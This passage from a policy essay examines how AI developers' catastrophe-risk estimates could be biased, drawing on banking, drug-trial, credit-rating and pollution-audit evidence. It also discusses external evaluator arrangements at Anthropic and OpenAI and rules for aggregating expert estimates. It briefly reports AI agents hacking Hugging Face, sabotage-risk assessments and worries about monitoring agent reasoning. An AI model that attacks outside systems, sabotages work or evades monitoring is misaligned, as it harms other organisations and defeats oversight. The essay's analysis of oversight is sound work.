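Banking regulators have for years used a similar arrangement for loan defaults, which, unlike catastrophes, are common enough to count. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank with its supervisor's approval can use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital against the loan, which is cheaper.

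German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a single bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the regulator's fixed risk weights. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) compared the two groups. They found that the banks' models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than those under the fixed weights, yet the banks held less capital against them. The financial crisis can't easily explain the difference, since it hit both groups.

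The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under their models. That suggests they knew about the extra risk and charged for it, while giving the regulator a lower figure.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared American banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower, so each bank was estimating the same probability of default. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the gap reached one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked at trading losses. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. After a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded that figure more often in the following quarter, and the effect was strongest when the financial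 system was under strain.

Banks can also overstate their risks. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, examined the same kind of daily figure at Canada's six largest banks. Over 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded the reported level about 74 times but did so only twice. Supervisors raise a bank's capital requirement if its losses exceed that level too often, so a bank with plenty of capital may prefer to overstate its risk by a wide margin.

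The bias therefore seems to depend on how much a bank needs a lower estimate and how likely it is to be caught underestimating. An AI company racing to release a model strongly needs a low estimate, and nobody will be able to check that estimate against a count of actual catastrophes.

### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies run many of the trials used to decide whether their products reach the market. In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The few papers available on harms showed no clear difference.

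The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on checks such as proper randomisation, and better on keeping people unaware of which treatment each patient received. An auditor with a standard checklist would have passed them. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

Some of the gap may come from how sponsors design the comparison. Heres, Davis and colleagues (*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, 2006) reviewed company-funded trials that each compared two newer antipsychotic drugs. In 90% of the trials, the reported outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, whichever drug that was. They identified possible reasons, including the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the findings. An AI developer has similar choices.

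Selective publication adds to the effect. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could measure it in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* because companies had registered 74 trials with the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials by the agency's count. Outsiders have no comparable list of the safety tests that AI companies start, so nobody can make the same comparison for those tests.

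However, *Industry Sponsorship Bias in Research Findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) found similar falls in cholesterol in sponsored and unsponsored trials of statins, after adjusting for the drug and the dose. This may be because a blood test leaves a sponsor little room for interpretation. If so, a developer's measurements of how often a safeguard blocks an attack deserve more trust than its judgment of what the remaining failures could lead to.

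### What outside reviewers of AI risk reports found

Anthropic has put more of its risk assessments through outside review than most developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw unredacted drafts and agreed with that assessment.

Later reviews led to changes in the reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revision that Anthropic had sent on March 3. It expected the public text to come to resemble the revision. Besides what Anthropic supplied, METR (2026) used its own evidence, including measurements of how long a task the model could complete. The May review of the February Risk Report, which found the "very low" grade for automated research inadequately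 supported, also went through two versions. METR was criticizing the argument for that grade, and the grade could still be right.

The August report shows how much wording can matter. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

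METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is evidence that a developer's public account was more reassuring than its private one, on a number close to a threshold in its own policy. The motive isn't documented, but Anthropic may have wanted to look cautious about an uncertain figure or to withhold information from competitors.

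The claim that developers also underestimate the risk of catastrophe is an inference from their incentives and from the record of banks and drug companies. Nobody has shown it by comparing estimates with outcomes, as Behn and colleagues did with defaults. There is also some evidence against it, since in the same August report Anthropic raised its own misalignment grade and disclosed the gap in its classifiers, neither of which helped its case.

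Readers can't settle the matter from METR's evidence because they can't see most of it. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its top-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

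Redactions were lighter in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger from AI agents working inside their companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. METR wrote the assessment itself instead of reviewing a developer's draft, so the companies didn't frame the argument first.

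### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

Credit ratings offer the best evidence on what happens when the organisation under review pays the reviewer. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged the companies. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, the difference disappeared, and its ratings rose most for weaker bonds and those where it could expect larger fees.

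The best-known failure came later, with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans that banks cut into slices of different risk. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) found that a leading agency often adjusted its own model's results by judgment, usually enlarging the top-rated slice. Bundles with bigger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. But *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2003), which tested whether agencies delayed downgrades to please the companies that paid them, concluded that concern for reputation mattered more. Investors could soon see whether a bond had deserved its rating, which gave agencies a reason to protect their reputations.

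METR avoids the most obvious version of this conflict by relying on donations instead of fees. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, also started with philanthropic funding. But donors who worry about AI may prefer to fund evaluators who share that worry. Donor-funded evaluators also still depend on the company for access to its models, which they can't get elsewhere.

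Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company wants from outside evaluators, including that they hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Its choices include METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's independence is harder to judge because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on the model. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it sells services built on the product it is evaluating.

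Anthropic also decides how much each evaluator may see and publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
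| 3 | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to level 2 | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

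The record of the antidepressant trials is most worrying at the first level. If a company has to approve publication, a favourable review is more likely to appear than a critical one, even if every reviewer is honest. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after its current review. That is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives the partner something to lose by being harsh. Nobody has shown that this incentive has affected SecureBio's work.

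According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish when negotiating the terms, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. To judge the risk, evaluators often need the information that a company most wants to protect.

Access close to that of an employee can help evaluators understand a developer's documents, but it can also make them less willing to criticise its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them is no better off than one with none. He also thinks that evaluators who share an office and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Both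 concerns are reasonable, but they are hard to address together because the conversations that explain the documents also create the friendships.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, three people who had lost their jobs at OpenAI claimed that the company had punished them for talking.

In July, OpenAI's own AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact. OpenAI fired him around the start of October, along with his colleagues Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

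Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

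OpenAI rejected this account. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising them. The full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

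The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, a news site published details of a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and the company began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. They asked to see the three researchers' Signal messages with him and found that some had set the messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

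Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Both sides agree that OpenAI was investigating a leak and that the investigation covered contact with an outside safety researcher. They disagree about whether the three researchers broke the rules and whether that was why OpenAI fired them. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three had also pressed for wider access for METR and objected to designs that would make models harder to monitor, which gives OpenAI a possible motive but doesn't show that it acted on it.

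Whichever account is true, the dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. An employee who can't tell which conversations might get her fired will probably have fewer of them, so METR would hear less from the people who know most. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling staff to share information with METR except in listed categories. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company, so it had not cut off outside evaluators. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

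Twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until there was independent oversight, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

CTech, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Other staff may have taken over the work. But a developer can also influence risk estimates by dissolving a team whose estimates it dislikes, though OpenAI may not have intended this.

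### The case for letting developers estimate

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, because they trained them, see how people use them and hold the records of what went wrong. METR used Anthropic's own figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. Excluding developers' estimates from the admissible range would leave the regulator with estimates from people who are less biased but much less well informed.

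The law also gives developers some reason to be honest. Anthropic announced its research threshold in a share prospectus in November, and American securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such documents. But a company that writes down an estimate of 0.002 and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, so its lawyers may prefer the word "low" or no estimate.

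Developers sometimes act against their short-term interests because of their own findings. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it hadn't established that the model could. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 cost both companies far more. But they came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems and politicians had begun to ask questions, so they don't show how the same companies would treat a worrying estimate that outsiders didn't know about.

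If developers' estimates are informative but too low, a regulator could admit them and correct them. If past comparisons showed that a company's estimates were half those of careful outsiders with full access, she could double a reported 0.0004 to 0.0008 and allow the release. But the size of the error might change with the company's need for a low number. The banking studies found that banks understated their risks most when they were short of capital. If a company under pressure had understated its risk fivefold, the correct figure would be 0.002, and doubling its estimate would have let through a release that she should have stopped. A company that knew about the correction could also halve its estimate before submitting it.

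## Which procedures make the range harder to capture?

An official who wants a particular verdict can usually find a respectable test that produces it. A panel's designers can make this harder by changing the formula so that no single estimate decides the verdict. They can also change the institution so that nobody with a stake in the verdict chooses the estimates.

### Dropping the extremes

Trimming means discarding the highest and lowest estimates before applying the rule. On the panel of six in the worked example, the regulator discards 0.05 and 0.00001. The highest remaining estimate is 0.0008, so she accepts the release. If a seventh expert joins and also estimates 0.05, trimming removes only one of the two 0.05 estimates, and she rejects the release.

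A competitor who wants a rejection therefore has to find two experts instead of one. But the regulator has also discarded the estimate of the sixth expert, who may have found a real danger. If she discards the k highest estimates, she rejects only when more than k estimates are above the limit. This rule doesn't distinguish planted estimates from sincere ones, so k high estimates of either kind can't force a rejection.

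Trimming also makes exclusion easier. If two experts honestly give 0.05, a company has to get both of them off the panel under the plain worst-case rule, but only one of them with trimming.

Discarding the highest estimate may remove honest warnings more often than planted ones, because one person often notices a new danger before others do. Suppose each of six experts has an independent 10% chance of noticing it. At least one will notice on 47% of such panels, but at least two will on only 11%. When at least one expert notices, a regulator who discards the highest estimate would lose the warning about three-quarters of the time. A competitor who has recruited one alarmed expert can probably recruit another, whose estimate would remain after the highest is discarded.

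Trimming has some mathematical support. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, give the example of combining judges' scores for an athlete when some judges may have been bribed. In their model, each expert reports "high" or "low", and up to k experts are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest reports and can work together. The goal is to minimise the worst-case regret, the extra error compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related. If error is the absolute distance from the truth, and adversaries are a small enough share of the panel, the best forecast comes from discarding the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest.

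With six experts and k = 1, one "high" report gives a forecast of 0, and two give 0.25. For a yes-or-no decision, the best method is to discard the same reports and follow one of the remaining experts at random. Two "high" reports would then lead to rejection a quarter of the time, which a regulator would struggle to defend in public.

The theorem fits a catastrophe panel poorly. Guo and Kong assume that all honest experts have equally accurate evidence, which rules out a dissenter who knows much more than the others. The error measure also counts a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas the regulator's limit of 0.001 implies that a missed catastrophe is far worse. When Guo and Kong allow more varied evidence and reports, they find that even a small group of adversaries can effectively attack the result.

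### Quantiles and capped weights

If the regulator always discards one estimate from each end, two planted experts are enough to capture the range, however large the panel is. With a quantile rule, she ignores a fixed share of the panel instead of a fixed number. For a panel of n experts and a chosen fraction p, Dietrich and List take the estimate at position pn, rounded up, counting from the lowest. With p = 0.8 and six experts, that is the fifth estimate, 0.0008, so she accepts. Dietrich and List justify a high quantile as a value that only a minority of the panel considers too low.

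Another option is to allow a range of weights for each expert, as in Yang's model, and use the highest resulting average. The table shows how many estimates of 0.05 a competitor must add to force a rejection. It covers the original panel of five and a panel of 500 in which each of the five original estimates comes from 100 experts. In the last row, each added expert can have a weight of up to 1%, and the original members share the remaining weight equally.

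| Rule | Entries of 0.05, panel of 5 | Entries of 0.05, panel of 500 | Can one higher estimate force rejection alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Maximum after dropping one from each end | 2 | 2 | No |
| 0.8 quantile | 2 | 126 | No |
| Weight of up to 1% for each added expert | 2 | 2 | Yes, if above about 0.068 |

On the large panel, the quantile rule gives by far the most protection against planted experts. But it also lets the regulator accept a release even when 125 panel members honestly estimate the risk at fifty times her limit.

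Very high estimates keep their influence when weights are capped. Adding one expert can't force a rejection if her estimate is 0.05, but it can if her estimate is 0.07. This is useful if she has strong evidence for the higher number, but it also gives a competitor a reason to find the most alarmed person available or persuade someone to exaggerate. Under a quantile rule, raising an estimate that is already above the result doesn't change the result.

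### Planted alarms or suppressed warnings?

The choice of formula should depend on where lone high estimates usually come from. On the panel of six, the expected risk exceeds the limit if the sixth expert has more than about a 1.4% chance of being right. If planted estimates are always wrong and honest dissenters are right one time in ten, the regulator should ignore a lone estimate of 0.05 only if more than 86% of such estimates are planted. The true threshold is probably higher, because a competitor may plant a sincere expert who turns out to be right.

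Nobody has good data on how often competitors plant experts or how often real warnings are suppressed, and a formula that trims high estimates would change both. If the regulator will discard one expert, a competitor has a strong reason to plant two. For now, companies choose most of the estimates behind their own releases, while competitors have few formal ways of putting an expert in front of a regulator. Suppressed warnings therefore seem more likely than planted ones, which is a reason not to trim high estimates automatically.

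A regulator could also use a lone high estimate to trigger an investigation. If one expert's estimate exceeded the limit, the regulator would postpone the release for a fixed period, say 60 days, while specialists with no connection to that expert examined the evidence. The estimate would count if any of them found it credible. Unlike trimming, this would give an honest dissenter a chance to persuade someone. A competitor could still cause a 60-day delay by planting an expert, and that might be enough to serve its purpose in a fast-moving industry.

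### Fixing the terms and separating the roles

Whatever the formula, the body that decides which estimates count should publish its terms before it sees any estimates. The terms should specify the catastrophe, the period, the tolerance limit, the qualifications for experts and the number of places on the panel. If the number of places is not fixed, an official can keep adding qualified people until the verdict changes.

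Published surveys show which groups tend to give high estimates, so fixed qualifications leave some room for bias. Drawing the panel by lottery from everyone who qualifies would further reduce that bias. If a competitor got five alarmed experts into a pool of 200, a random panel of six would include at least one of them only 14% of the time. But if those five are the only people who have noticed a real danger, 86% of random panels will miss it. The body could correct for this by inviting written evidence from the whole pool.

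The body that admits estimates should also be separate from the developer and from whoever makes the final decision. The developer has an obvious conflict of interest. The problem with letting the decision-maker choose the panel is subtler, because she can decide what she wants, appoint experts who will support it, and then say she merely followed the rule. In the EU, for example, the Commission both selects the scientific panel and decides whether to restrict a model.

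Separation would work better if the admitting body judged each candidate's qualifications and reasoning with the final number removed. This wouldn't always hide the number, since some candidates have already published theirs and an argument often reveals its approximate conclusion. But the official would at least have to judge the argument before checking whether its conclusion suited him.

### Reasons, appeals and minority reports

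A rejected expert should receive written reasons that address her evidence, and be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision. If someone challenges an expert's inclusion, the body that admitted the expert should also give its reasons, since adding an estimate can distort the risk decision as much as excluding one.

Appeals favour people with the time and money to pursue them. A company can contest every high estimate, while a researcher at a small non-profit may be unable to contest even one estimate. Deciding appeals from written submissions, at public expense, would narrow that gap.

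Whether a disputed estimate counts during an appeal also matters. If it counts until the appeal ends, a competitor can delay a release by nominating unqualified people. If it doesn't, the company benefits from a slow appeal, because the model may be on the market before the expert wins. The simplest remedy is a short deadline for deciding appeals, set before any release decision.

An expert who loses her appeal, or whose estimate the formula leaves out, should still be able to publish a minority report. Feynman was famous enough to get his criticism into the Challenger report, but most panel members have less leverage, and a right to publish would protect them. The minority report should contain a number as well as a warning because, as the sea-level case showed, officials who compare numbers with a limit tend to overlook text.

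Minority reports also have a drawback, because a regulator who has ignored a dissenter can cite the published report as proof that the process was open. She should therefore have to respond to the report in writing before the release, even if the formula allows her to accept the risk.

### Publishing the pivotal estimates

Readers can judge a decision more easily if they know which estimates it depends on. For the panel of six under the worst-case rule, the regulator could write: "We reject the release. Without the estimate of 0.05, we would accept it." The regulator should also give the expert's reasons for that estimate and say who nominated the expert. Journalists and specialists could then focus on the one estimate that decides the outcome.

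But a list of individually pivotal estimates can mislead. If two experts both give 0.05, removing either estimate leaves the other, so neither is pivotal and the list is empty, even though the verdict depends entirely on the two together. The regulator should instead publish the smallest group of estimates whose removal would reverse the verdict. On this panel that group has two members, and the regulator should tell readers if the same competitor nominated both.

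She should also publish any excluded estimates that would have changed the verdict. The regulator accepts on the panel of six with trimming, and would still accept if any one estimate were removed. But if the admitting body had turned away another expert who gave 0.05, that exclusion would have decided the outcome, and readers who saw only the admitted estimates couldn't tell.

If the regulator publishes the pivotal expert's name, an interested party knows exactly whom to discredit, sue or hire. The regulator could withhold her name while publishing her estimate, her reasoning and who nominated her. That would protect her from some pressure, but in a small field colleagues could often guess who she was.

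### The auditors of Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat is the strongest evidence that changes like these can work. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to submit yearly audits from firms they chose and paid. Auditors already had to be certified and could lose their certificates for dishonesty, and there was a limit on how long one firm could audit the same plant.

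Those safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year trial they ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, in which they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

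At plants under the old system, auditors reported only 7% above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks put 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks showed no such cluster, so the plants weren't simply aiming for the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

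The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. At least part of the improvement therefore came from changing the firms' incentives.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

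Duflo and colleagues can't tell which part of the package mattered most, because they introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they didn't randomise its timing. They also warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so that neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits whom, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. (J-PAL is the research network to which the four economists belong.)

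AI regulators could copy the central payments fairly easily. Back-checks are harder, because nobody can take a second reading of the probability of catastrophe. Reviewers could repeat some of the measurements behind it, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard, but they would have to repeat a much larger share than in Gujarat. An audit team there could cover up to 15 plants a year. A team that falsified readings at all 15, each with a one-in-five chance of a back-check, would escape every check less than 4% of the time. With the same chance of a back-check, an evaluator who writes one report a year about one developer would escape 80% of the time.

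Randomly assigning auditors to plants works best when there are many of both. There are only a few leading AI developers and a few groups able to evaluate them, and the groups have different specialities. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. AI evaluators probably need that time too, but longer assignments also give them more time to become dependent on the developer.

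### Three proposals for AI

Several proposals would apply some of these ideas to AI. They mostly concern who examines a model and who pays, so they would affect the evidence behind the estimates more than the decision about which ones count.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet published criteria, rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

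If a shared fund chose the assessors, a company could not dismiss one who gave it a bad report. But the companies would still supply most of the money, and they share an interest in reassuring results. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's choices can threaten to leave. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money, which would give the industry influence over the rules from the start. A compulsory levy, with no industry votes on appointments, would be safer.

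A second proposal, from the non-profit Fathom, would have the government set safety standards and license private organisations to certify that AI developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would gain some protection from legal liability.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that developers would shop for the most lenient verifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. The government had certified those agencies too. A strict verifier would lose customers immediately, whereas a lenient one might lose its licence years later if something went wrong. Scholl adds that assigning verifiers at random would stop the shopping but destroy the competition that is supposed to make them improve.

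The Gujarat trial is a partial answer to that last point. Under the new system, auditors there competed for an accuracy bonus instead of for clients. Licensed verifiers could do the same wherever someone can repeat their measurements. Nobody can check judgments about catastrophe this way, so Scholl's dilemma remains for them. Gujarat's old system also supports his main objection, since its auditors were certified and still misreported.

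Even honest audits can be useless if their scope is badly chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Legal protection for developers who pass an assessment makes this worse, because passing a narrow one could shield them from claims about harms that nobody assessed.

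The third proposal, embedded evaluators, is already under way at Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't examine those procedures by testing the model alone.

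Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. It acknowledges that this may achieve little if the findings have no influence on the developer's decisions. The choice of claims can also introduce bias, because evaluators who spend months on four claims may never examine a danger those claims don't cover.

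OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

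That right is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing. But suppose an employee tells Apollo that she puts the risk at 0.05, and OpenAI won't confirm the conversation. Apollo probably couldn't publish her estimate, since it can't independently verify what she believes. Under these terms, OpenAI could keep a pivotal estimate out of the public range without disputing it.

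Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. He also points out that the main audience for one assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role resemble contract work. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run.

Who should pay evaluators is also unsettled. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money," in a report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while the non-profits it is talking to would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators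 shouldn't do other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems to conflict with that proposal.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main remaining weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Back-checkers could collude with auditors |
| Pooled fund | The fund | AI companies jointly, perhaps with donors | Companies could influence the fund or withdraw |
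| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developers can shop for leniency |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer or donors | Developer controls access and some disclosures |

### Capturing the admitting body

An independent admitting body would be an attractive target, because a company that influenced it could affect every future panel. The company could do this without bribery, by lobbying over appointments, pushing for a smaller budget or offering members jobs when their terms end. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may later work for the companies they assessed, and members of the admitting body would face the same temptation. Campaign groups and donors who want AI development to slow down could use similar methods to fill the body with people who share their view.

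Long fixed terms, guaranteed funding and a waiting period before members can work for an interested party would all make the range harder to capture. Choosing panels by lottery would also leave less room for discretion, but someone still has to decide who enters the pool, and a random draw from a biased pool will tend to produce a biased panel. If 80% of the pool had been chosen for their low estimates, about a quarter of six-member panels would be made up entirely of those people.

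The government could also audit the admitting body by having a separate group decide a random sample of its cases again, with the candidates' estimates removed. Suppose that over several years the body had excluded 20 of 50 candidates with estimates above the limit, but only 5 of 50 with estimates below it. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand. It might still be justified if the high estimates had weaker support, but that explanation would be hard to believe if the second group excluded candidates with high and low estimates at about the same rate.

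This check needs dozens of decisions, so it would reveal a pattern of bias too late to correct the early ones. It could not show whether the body had wrongly excluded a particular expert from a panel. The second group would also need protection from the same lobbying and job offers, especially once companies realised that its findings could discredit the first.
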